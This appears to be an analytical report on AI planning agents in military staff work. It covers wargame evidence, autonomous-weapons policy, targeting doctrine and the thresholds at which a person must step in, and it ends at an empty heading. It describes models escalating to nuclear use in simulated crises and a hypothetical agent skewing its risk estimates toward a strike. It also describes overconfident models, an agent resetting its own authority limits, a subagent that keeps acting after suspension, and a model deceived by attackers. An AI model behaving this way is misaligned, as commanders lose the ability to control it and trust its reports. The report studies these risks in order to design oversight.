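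The players took about thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay partly to anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they see, and partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

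Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since it describes one team on one day, without a matching team that planned the same game by hand and might have made the same mistake. Still, it matters for the experiments that time planning in seconds, because a team that spends half an hour building on a bad draft loses the time saved in producing it. A separate checker, like the one for the cargo flight's routes, could also have caught the mistake.

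Wilcox and Metcalf draw a stronger conclusion from an exercise earlier that month, in which Army strategists in training planned a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The model's output never mentioned Taiwan, and they argue that language models only extend patterns in their training data, so the models cannot infer anything useful about a situation without precedent. The exercise doesn't support so general a claim. The students also missed Taiwan, neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it, and the article doesn't record anyone asking the model what the proposal had left out.

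Instructors at the Marine Corps' staff college came to nearly the opposite view. Their students used a language model in several planning exercises, and the instructors report in War on the Rocks that it was most clearly useful for divergent thinking, when a group tries to widen its range of ideas, especially during mission analysis. Both accounts can be right if the order of work matters. A team that writes down its own ideas first can use the model to add to them, whereas a team that starts with the model's plan may never look far beyond it. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves recommend thinking about a problem before putting it to the software.

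### Language models in simulated crises

In the cyber-attack exercise, the model's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students eventually proposed. If agents tend to recommend force, a staff that starts from their drafts may end up with a more violent plan than it would have written alone.

Researchers have looked for such tendencies by having models play the leaders of rival states. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, read this work as a sign that models can respond to an adversary and reason about escalation. But in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models playing opposing leaders in nuclear crises used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to concede or withdraw.

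There are good reasons to doubt that such results apply to military planning. In Payne's games both players were language models, so the games do not show whether humans would have escalated less in the same position. A scenario built around nuclear confrontation encourages nuclear moves, and a model may treat a fictional war as a game to be won. Staff officers, unlike heads of state, work within an intent that somebody else has set, and a brigade planning a supply flight has no nuclear option. A tendency in one version of a model may disappear or get worse in the next.

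The student exercise avoids one of these problems because people and a model considered the same crisis. But the students had longer to reflect than the model did before its first answer, and they had presumably discussed their final policy over several rounds. A fairer test would compare the model's first answer with the students' first answers, or let both revise.

Testers could check a planning agent for this tendency by giving it the same mission many times, always with a workable peaceful option, and counting how often it recommends an attack. On the cargo flight, the commander wants to avoid attacking the air-defence site, so an open proposal to destroy it would be easy to reject. The bias would be harder to notice if the agent rated every detour as slightly more dangerous than the evidence supports, until a strike looked like the only way to deliver the blood. Comparing the agent's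 risk figures with the route calculator's would reveal this.

### What staffs lose if they stop planning

Almost all of this evidence comes from plans judged on paper, without anyone having to refuel the aircraft or move the units in them. Players in the War College game did have to face the consequences of their plan, which is how they found its flaw. At the staff college, scorers compared two briefings, and no opposing player tried to defeat either plan. Testing against an opponent might matter more for agents than for people, because an enemy who learns that a planning tool always favours the lowest-risk valley can wait there.

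The participants at the staff college were students, who may work more slowly than a practised staff and so make the software look better. They may also trust it more, or less, than experienced officers would.

What a staff learns by doing the work is the hardest thing to measure. An officer who has compared the cargo flight's routes by hand remembers that the lake route is attractive only if the missile site is where the drone crew saw it. If a new report places the site elsewhere, the officer knows at once which part of the plan has failed. Someone who received a finished comparison from an agent may have to ask the agent, which jamming may make unreachable.

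Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good staff officers treat the commander's problem as their own, and that the person who briefs a plan has to own its consequences. They advise officers to stop using the software when they notice that they no longer understand the plan, and to work without it until they do. Officers who don't practise analysis may also lose the skill over time, or never acquire it. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reducing planning to the click of a button could weaken critical analysis in later generations of leaders.

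Weist and Kepley take the objection seriously but think good practice answers it. They argue that agents free a staff from routine synthesis, leaving more time for framing the problem and for ethical judgement. That may be true of experienced officers, who learned the routine work before handing it over, but it is less clear for juniors, who often learn to frame a problem by doing the routine parts first. Their experiment can't settle the question because it measured the products, not what the students understood afterwards.

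No test of understanding is reported for any of these experiments, though one would not be difficult to add. After both groups finished, the organisers could take away the software, change one important fact and time how long each group took to repair its plan. Repeating this after six months of working with agents would show whether the skill had faded.

In the meantime, a brigade could plan one flight in five by hand and compare each plan with the agent's. This would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and the brigade would have to do it on quiet days.

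## Which decisions do law, policy and doctrine keep for people?

The brigade reserved the decision to launch the cargo flight for the commander and let the agent divert the aircraft within approved corridors. No higher authority required the brigade to make either choice. Rules that reserve decisions for people mostly concern the use of force, so they affect strikes much more than supply flights. They only partly cover the software that plans both.

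The law of armed conflict binds states and individuals in war. National policy, which in the United States mostly means Defense Department directives, binds the department's staff, and senior officials can waive or rewrite it. Doctrine describes how forces should fight, and commanders may depart from it when they have good reason.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of planners

Under the law of war, the principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), doubts about whether autonomous weapons could comply with both principles are among the reasons that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban them.

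The law places duties on people and leaves open which tools they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Because this duty covers planners, staff officers share it with the commander. An agent cannot hold a legal duty, so officers who adopt a target it proposes still have to verify the target.

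The law could limit the cargo flight's route even though the flight attacks nobody. The First Geneva Convention protects aircraft used only for medical transport while they fly at heights, times and routes that the warring sides have agreed. The brigade has no such agreement and relies on staying clear of the missiles. With one, the aircraft could lose its protection if the agent chose a detour, so the brigade would have to narrow the agent's corridors to the agreed route.

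### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgement

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which revised a 2012 directive. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

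Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. This doesn't oblige anyone to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 official paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement varies between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander could exercise it before launch by setting an area, a time limit and a type of target. The weapon would then find its own targets.

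The directive also requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to see clearly which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire.

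Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Prototypes in operational use need the review too, because they count as fielded. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review, which could conflict with the Pentagon's aim of adopting commercial models within 30 days of their release.

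### Why a planning agent may fall outside it

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The table applies these exclusions to five examples.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed cargo aircraft with an agent choosing its route | No | No |
| Planning agent that ranks targets for an officer and controls no weapon | Probably not | No |
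| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | No, because of an exemption for local defence |
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |

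The second row matters most for military planning. An agent that reads intelligence reports and gives an officer a ranked list of targets has no weapon attached to it. If it were nevertheless counted as part of the weapon that eventually fires, it would be a semi-autonomous function, because the definition allows software to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected targets as long as an operator decides which to attack. The requirements on testing and design would then apply, but the senior review would not. Formally, an officer who approves hundreds of listed targets in a day has selected every one, though such approval may mean little in practice.

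The directive could apply if the brigade added equipment to the cargo aircraft, such as a jammer that selects which enemy radars to disrupt. The aircraft might then no longer count as unarmed, because the directive also covers non-lethal force. It would probably still not need the senior review, under an exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials interpret the directive too narrowly. They still consider only whether the drone or munition is an autonomous weapon, although the software that directs the drones may select the targets. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or in command software.

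They are right that the directive defines systems by what they do, not what they are made of. But their proposal has two versions. Under the definition itself, an agent that only recommends would remain outside the directive. They also write that the change would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That would include every targeting assistant and perhaps the brigade's agent, since another unit might fire at the missile site after the agent drafts a new position for it. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, because reviewing every agent that contributes information to a strike would overwhelm three senior officials.

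Softer rules apply to planning software. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which mainly concern oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for tactical decision-making. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten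 posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction.

The Pentagon has been firmer about code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers who used AI to rewrite the check that keeps the cargo aircraft out of closed airspace would need a person's approval. It is less clear whether the rule covers a short script that an agent writes and runs during a planning task.

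### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. In July, Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. By early December the department had apparently not announced a new text, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

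The memorandum gives some idea of what the updated directive might contain. It says AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must respect the chain of command. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop more than a human in the loop. The memorandum does not require anyone to approve individual strikes, although the updated directive could.

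Horowitz, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. He and Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, assess it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz thinks the emphasis on accountable commanders is right but doubts that people will trust this White House to put it into practice. He oversaw the previous revision, so he knows the subject well and has a stake in its approach.

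By law the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so Congress may see a new directive before the public does. The secretary must also tell Congress when the department waives the senior review. Legislators may add rules of their own. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that one committee had approved such rules, an early step towards a law.

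### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It then envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

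The document also warns that AI in targeting raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and needs clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. It cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on automation states that machines don't replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing within their area whatever tool they use. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process involving exercises and wargames.

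A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply and the chapter can both be true, since the official described present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The reply would still be true if agents initiated many actions that nobody had classed as critical.

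The phrase "human in the loop" also has different meanings in these texts. The Congressional Research Service uses it for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. In the doctrine, it means that a human has to initiate the action. In ordinary engineering use, it means that a person has to approve before the system acts. Suppose an agent detects a launcher in a radar feed, drafts a plan to strike it and waits for approval. An engineer would call this a human in the loop, and so would the Congressional Research Service if an officer then chose the launcher as a target. It might not meet the doctrine's definition, because the agent may already have initiated the action.

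Under the doctrine, software could initiate decisions that kill people while a person monitors. The brigade's rule already allows this arrangement for detours, but a wrong detour inside the corridors mostly wastes fuel and time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI models have tried to set limits too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that barred the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop the limits. According to AP, Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in response.

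Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The June memorandum supports that position on practical grounds, since a supplier might disable or alter a system while troops depend on it. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can do so without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

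The exclusion was still in place in the autumn. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that Anthropic remained a security risk and that giving up its models had not been hard. The department was using models from Google, OpenAI and xAI instead, according to the Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. Neither that report nor AP's June account mentions a final court ruling, so the legal question may well still be open.

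Neither of Anthropic's limits would affect the cargo flight. The limit on weapons would probably also permit an agent that ranks targets for officers to approve, and the military did use Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran. On weapons, the company and Directive 3000.09 put the boundary in nearly the same place, where a weapon chooses its target without a person. The dispute was about who may set the boundary, and whether it is a promise to a supplier or a policy that the government can change on its own. Nguyen considers whether the authority lies with the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress, and concludes that Congress should set the limits in law. That would make it harder for a company or a defence secretary to move the boundary alone.

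### Positions outside the United States

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017. The group has considered both political declarations and binding regulation, but it works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that international bodies still had no agreed definition of these weapons. The United States does not support a ban. It argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and it promoted a political declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned.

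A parallel series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed its non-binding blueprint in Seoul the following year, but China did not. Davidovic writes that the CCW and REAIM processes both centre on human judgement and control suited to the context. She argues that agents undermine this at an earlier stage of the decision than participants in these talks assume. A person may approve the final strike, but by then an agent has decided which sensors to consult, how to interpret conflicting reports and what counts as enough evidence. She therefore concludes that militaries cannot justify using agents built on language models for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings for the foreseeable future. She rejects a ban on those uses as unrealistic.

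Britain, NATO and China published their own positions before the current planning agents existed. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China proposed a much narrower definition of the weapons at issue, which covers only those that, among other things, people cannot stop once they have started. Very few real systems meet that condition, so a ban based on it would prohibit little. None of these positions specifies what a person must decide when software only proposes a plan.

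### Machine speed or a fixed human decision

Supporters of more autonomy argue that software that can navigate and choose targets by itself would keep working when the radio link is jammed and would let a few people direct many machines. CSIS estimates that a strike by a single small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and that jamming the link makes most such drones useless. Bondar and Mande also argue on moral grounds that robots should take risks in place of soldiers, citing an April 2026 rescue mission in Iran that used 155 aircraft to recover the two-person crew of one fighter. They consider waiting a risk because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates, and they recommend experimenting in exercises now.

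The argument about Russia is weaker than it looks. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If the first statement is right, the United States has more time than the second implies. Michael, who favours rapid adoption, said in the autumn that the military was still quite conservative in using AI and that people did most of the work of developing targets. That is hard to reconcile with reports that software ranked about a thousand targets in the first day of the Iran war. Michael also has an interest in playing down AI's role while a strike on a school is under investigation.

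People who want to always require a human decision give different reasons. Amodei's argument rests on reliability, so better evidence about how well the technology works could change the answer. Guterres objects in principle, so a more accurate weapon would not meet his objection. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, takes a position between them. AP reported that he told a conference he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend it.

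The argument that speed justifies acting without human approval is strongest when missiles are seconds away from a ship. Directive 3000.09 already lets supervised weapons fire in that situation without approval for each target. The argument is weakest for planning that takes staffs hours or days, where an agent can speed up the drafting and still leave the final choice to a commander. In-flight changes to the cargo aircraft's route fall between these two situations, because the commander may have a minute to decide and the radio link may fail before the answer arrives.

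## How does a concept of operations decide when a person must step in?

Law and policy leave most decisions about the cargo flight to the brigade, so the brigade must specify in its concept of operations which of them the agent may not make alone. It does this by setting intervention thresholds, which are conditions, stated in advance, at which the agent must stop and a person must decide. There is little public guidance on where to set them. Scale AI concedes that how and when people need to exercise judgement over such systems "remains to be fully defined".

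### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rule that reserves a type of decision for a person. On the cargo flight, only the commander may order the launch, regardless of the agent's confidence or the time available.

The route checker and the upload tool can detect a departure from the mission envelope, which makes it a usable trigger for a person to step in. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot gives a reason to prefer such limits to an operator's sense that something looks odd. If one corner of an aircraft's patrol area closes, a person would probably follow the new boundary, while an agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but the agent's choice might be the better one. With a clear limit on area, the operator can quickly see whether a surprising route is also a forbidden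 one.

The limits also have to cover the combined effect of many small actions. According to a commentary published by the Modern War Institute, steps that each look permissible can add up to serious harm that a check on single steps will miss. For example, the lake route takes 42 minutes against a 60-minute deadline, so three six-minute detours could use up the whole margin while staying inside the approved corridors.

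Low confidence or conflicting data is a third reason to stop. Some signs are measurable, such as the distance between two reported positions, the age of the latest observation, or a disagreement between the image classifier and an intelligence report. The agent's stated confidence is a much weaker trigger.

Finally, an action can need approval because a mistake would do too much harm, however unlikely the mistake is. This criterion separates actions that a rule about types of action would treat the same, such as reassigning a maintenance unit and reassigning the main force's guard. The cargo flight's 15% ceiling on the chance of losing the aircraft works this way.

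All four triggers can come too late if they apply only to the last step. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that in strikes, algorithms may by then have positioned forces and ranked the targets. On the supply flight, an intelligence officer should therefore check the list of sources before the agent compares routes. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, but they don't suggest values for those thresholds. For systems that carry out tasks under supervision, they also want regular reviews, which could catch a problem that no trigger covers.

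### What staffs already do

Military staffs have long planned when a commander will have to decide. They mark decision points, which can be events or places on the map. Byerly explains in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* that a decision point shows when a decision is required, but not what the decision should be. For the cargo flight, the lake is a natural decision point because the aircraft can still turn off there towards several routes.

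A commander's critical information requirements are the facts the commander needs to decide in time. According to NDU Press (2024), they consist of priority intelligence requirements and friendly force information requirements. An example of the first is whether the air-defence site has moved, and an example of the second is how much fuel the aircraft has left.

Staffs connect these facts to decisions in a table called a decision support template. The version in Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) lists each decision point with its criteria, possible action, risk and time sensitivity. A companion chart has the form "if this and if that, then consider action 1", where "consider" leaves the choice to the commander. A brigade could turn the chart into instructions for an agent by replacing "consider" with either "do" or "stop and ask".

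The J7 paper also separates facts that call for a decision from events that somebody only needs to hear about. For these events, headquarters keep a matrix showing whom to wake. In the example, a major clash with the enemy alerts several senior officers and a minor one alerts only one. The paper advises staffs to specify what counts as notification, who receives it and how soon. This matters for an agent because a warning on an unwatched screen reaches no one. The time limits also have to fit the mission. One sample list requires a report when a command-and-control site loses communications for more than two hours, but the cargo flight would be long over by then.

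Delegated approval levels determine who may accept a risk. The Department of the Army's *Risk Management* (2021), a manual for all Army units, rates hazards on five levels of probability and four of severity, and combines the two into a risk level of low, medium, high or extremely high. If subordinates can't take precautions that bring the risk within the limit their commander has set, they must pass the decision up to the next level of command.

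This matrix is too coarse to choose between the cargo flight's routes. As a rough guide, the manual rates a harmful event as "frequent" if it would happen about once in 500 exposures. If each flight counts as one exposure, the lake route's 2% chance of loss would mean about ten losses in 500 flights. That puts it in the "frequent" column with the valley route, which is five times as dangerous. Both routes are rated extremely high risk, whether the staff classes the loss of the aircraft as critical or catastrophic. The matrix can show that a senior commander should decide whether to accept the risk of flying at all, but the agent needs a numerical limit for its choices after that.

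Rules of engagement work similarly for the use of force, since they can require a higher commander's approval before forces use a particular weapon or attack a particular type of target.

These tools were built for people, who can be expected to report events that aren't on the list. A watch officer who hears that the forward unit is retreating will tell the commander, even if nobody listed a retreat as a trigger. An agent might do the same, but the brigade cannot count on it.

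### When a referral is worth the delay

An agent that refers every decision to a person saves the staff no work. A simple rule helps them decide which referrals are worthwhile. Let e be the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L the harm from acting on a wrong proposal, m the share of errors that the reviewer misses, and D the harm from the delay that a referral causes.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is e × L. If a person reviews the proposal first, the flight pays D every time and still pays L for the errors the reviewer misses, which makes D + e × m × L. Review pays when the first amount is larger than the second:

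e × L × (1 − m) > D

The commander's weight w lets L and D both be measured in minutes of delay. For small risks, setting w at 200 is equivalent to counting the loss of the aircraft as 200 minutes of delay. If an error would mean losing the aircraft and a review takes two minutes, L is 200 and D is 2.

| Error | Reviewer | L | D | Refer when e is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the aircraft | Misses nothing (m = 0) | 200 | 2 | 1% |
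| Loses the aircraft | Misses 60% (m = 0.6) | 200 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Adds a one-in-five chance of loss | Misses nothing | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Adds a one-in-five chance of loss | Misses 60% | 40 | 2 | 12.5% |

Review is less useful when the reviewer is worse, so the threshold rises and the agent refers fewer cases, even though the agent is no more reliable. The 60% is only an illustration, and a real value has to come from experiments with reviewers.

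In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of the rule for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The agent should refer a case to the reviewer when the agent's chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error). With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 200, that threshold is 99%, which matches the first row.

The rule assumes that a reviewer can miss an error but never spoil a good proposal. This is reasonable when an officer checks a finished route for closed airspace, but less so when the officer plans a new route. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers the second case, where a junior agent hands the whole task to a senior agent that also makes mistakes. If the senior is right 90% of the time and the other costs stay the same, the junior should hand over only when its own chance of error exceeds 11%. The threshold is 1.1% for an officer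 who only checks the proposal and misses 10% of errors. The concept of operations should therefore state whether the officer is to check the agent's proposal or replace it.

The staff can use this arithmetic before the flight to decide how wide to make the corridors and which changes need approval. An agent that recalculated its thresholds in flight would in effect be setting the limits of its own authority.

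### Why reserved decisions stay outside the rule

Suppose the agent has a strong record and its launch proposal has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Multiplying that chance by 200 minutes gives an expected loss of one minute, less than the two minutes a review takes. Under the rule, the agent would launch the aircraft without asking the commander.

Under the rule, a person serves only to catch errors. At launch, the commander also accepts the risk to the aircraft and takes responsibility for the result. The commander may also know something the agent has no record of, such as a phone call saying that another unit will need the aircraft in an hour. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the Pentagon to organise agents as subordinates and let them act while their commander is out of reach. He runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby and favours giving them more freedom,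 but he accepts that appointing an agent to a post does not make it answerable as it would a person. He concludes that commanders must own every authority and risk.

Urgency makes the problem worse, because D rises as the wounded get closer to death, and the rule then calls for fewer reviews. The commander would stop reviewing the most serious missions first. The problem is even clearer with attacks, because the people who decide on them have a legal duty to verify the target, whatever the agent's estimated error rate.

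Anyone who wanted to avoid a review could also adjust L or D until the calculation no longer required one. This wouldn't work for a reserved decision, which doesn't depend on those values.

### When the agent misjudges its own reliability

The rule needs a trustworthy value for e. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that 95% of the proposals it calls 95% certain are right. Suppose an agent puts its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, and an error would lose the aircraft. It would act alone, with an expected loss of ten minutes, although a two-minute check by a perfect reviewer would prevent the error.

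DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates under particular conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

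The models also differed in how readily they asked for help when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano kept referring cases until about 91%. All eight are older models and none of the tasks was military, so these numbers won't carry over to a current planning agent. But a brigade whose supplier replaces the model every few months should expect the new one to ask for help at a different point, and should measure that point again.

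When GPT-5-mini was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral and given more room to reason, its share of correct decisions to act or refer rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A smaller model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained to do the calculation step by step got nearly every case right. When they removed the prediction's stated accuracy, the model's score fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy and used that instead. An ordinary program can do the multiplication without any training, but finding e is difficult.

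Human intuition about which tasks are hard is a poor guide to where an agent will fail. Nichols, citing results from the research organisation METR, notes that Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A staff would therefore have to estimate e separately for reading reports, choosing sources and setting up the route calculator.

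Good estimates also need many cases. If the agent makes no errors in 300 similar proposals, the brigade can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At two flights a day, collecting 300 proposals would take five months, and a model update could make the record obsolete before then.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe another problem. The system learns whether it was right only in the cases it refers, so if it becomes overconfident about some type of case, it stops referring them and gets no feedback to correct the error. Their method uses a pessimistic estimate of reliability until enough reviews have come in, so it refers more cases early on. The brigade could also send a random sample of unreferred decisions to an officer after each flight, when checking them delays nobody.

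Another option is to take e from something other than the agent's own assessment. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for online content moderation by training a separate model to estimate whether the language model's answer is correct, using signs such as missing evidence or a gap in the written policy. For the cargo flight, the equivalent signs would be old reports, conflicting positions and unspecified values. The brigade would still need enough past cases to find out how often each sign accompanies a mistake.

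An enemy may deceive the model, which is another reason to keep the checks outside it. The Modern War Institute commentary cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers led a model to treat the attack as an authorised exercise.

### What a queue does to the threshold

The two-minute delay holds only if the reviewer is free. Suppose referrals arrive at random and one officer handles them all in turn, with reviews that vary in length but average four minutes. The officer can handle at most 15 an hour. If r is the share of time the officer is busy, the standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 4 × r / (1 − r) minutes before a review starts.

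| Referrals an hour | Officer busy | Average wait | Still undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 1.5 minutes | 16% |
| 8 | 53% | 4.6 minutes | 31% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 61% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 85% |

Going from 8 to 12 referrals an hour increases the work by half but more than triples the wait. If each hour-long flight produces three referrals, four aircraft flying at once are enough to reach 12 an hour.

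D should include the time a case waits for review. At 12 referrals an hour, a two-minute check takes 18 minutes including the wait. For an error that would lose the aircraft, this raises the referral threshold from 1% to 9% with a perfect reviewer, or from 2.5% to 22.5% with one who misses 60% of errors. Each referral also lengthens the wait for those behind it. Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold therefore changes with the backlog, and that a full queue makes referral impossible. In their tests on mathematics and medical questions, a method that ignored the queue did as well as theirs while reviewers kept pace, but much worse once cases piled up. They assumed that reviewers were always right, but tired officers make mistakes.

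An overloaded brigade has better options than letting the agent make more decisions. It could add a second officer to share the queue, which would cut the 16-minute wait to under one minute, or it could launch fewer flights. A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks suggests including the operator's available attention in the risk calculation, so a flight that is safe at noon may be too risky during a busy night.

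Faster agents will add to the pressure. The head of US Army Cyber Command said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Even if checking that work took a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, it would take more than two weeks.

### When nobody answers or the link drops

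The concept of operations must specify how long the agent waits for an answer and what happens next. The Modern War Institute commentary proposes that the system hold for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. The operator gets one of four outcomes: act, hand over to a person, hold or abort.

This works well for a strike, because a weapon that doesn't fire leaves things as they were. It also works for the cargo flight before launch. Once the aircraft is in the air, there is no neutral option, since keeping to its old route may take it into missile range. The commander therefore has to choose a fallback before launch. The test pilot in War on the Rocks had a similar fallback, a heading planned in advance, and sent the aircraft onto it when an agent turned the wrong way during the first live flight with the new software.

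Because the aircraft follows its stored route once the radio link fails, every upload must be a complete route that ends in a landing. If the agent sends the aircraft to circle over the lake while an officer decides, and the link then drops, the aircraft will circle until its fuel runs out unless the file also contains a next step. A safe version would be "circle for four minutes, then fly home and land", which an approved route can replace if the link holds.

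An order to stop the agent must reach every part of it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a subagent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article proposes that the people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain such actions within the time the mission requires. For the cargo flight, the simplest way to do this is to close the upload tool, since every subagent needs it to reach the aircraft. The operator should then check the tool's own log to confirm that it sent nothing more.

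### A threshold sheet for the resupply flight

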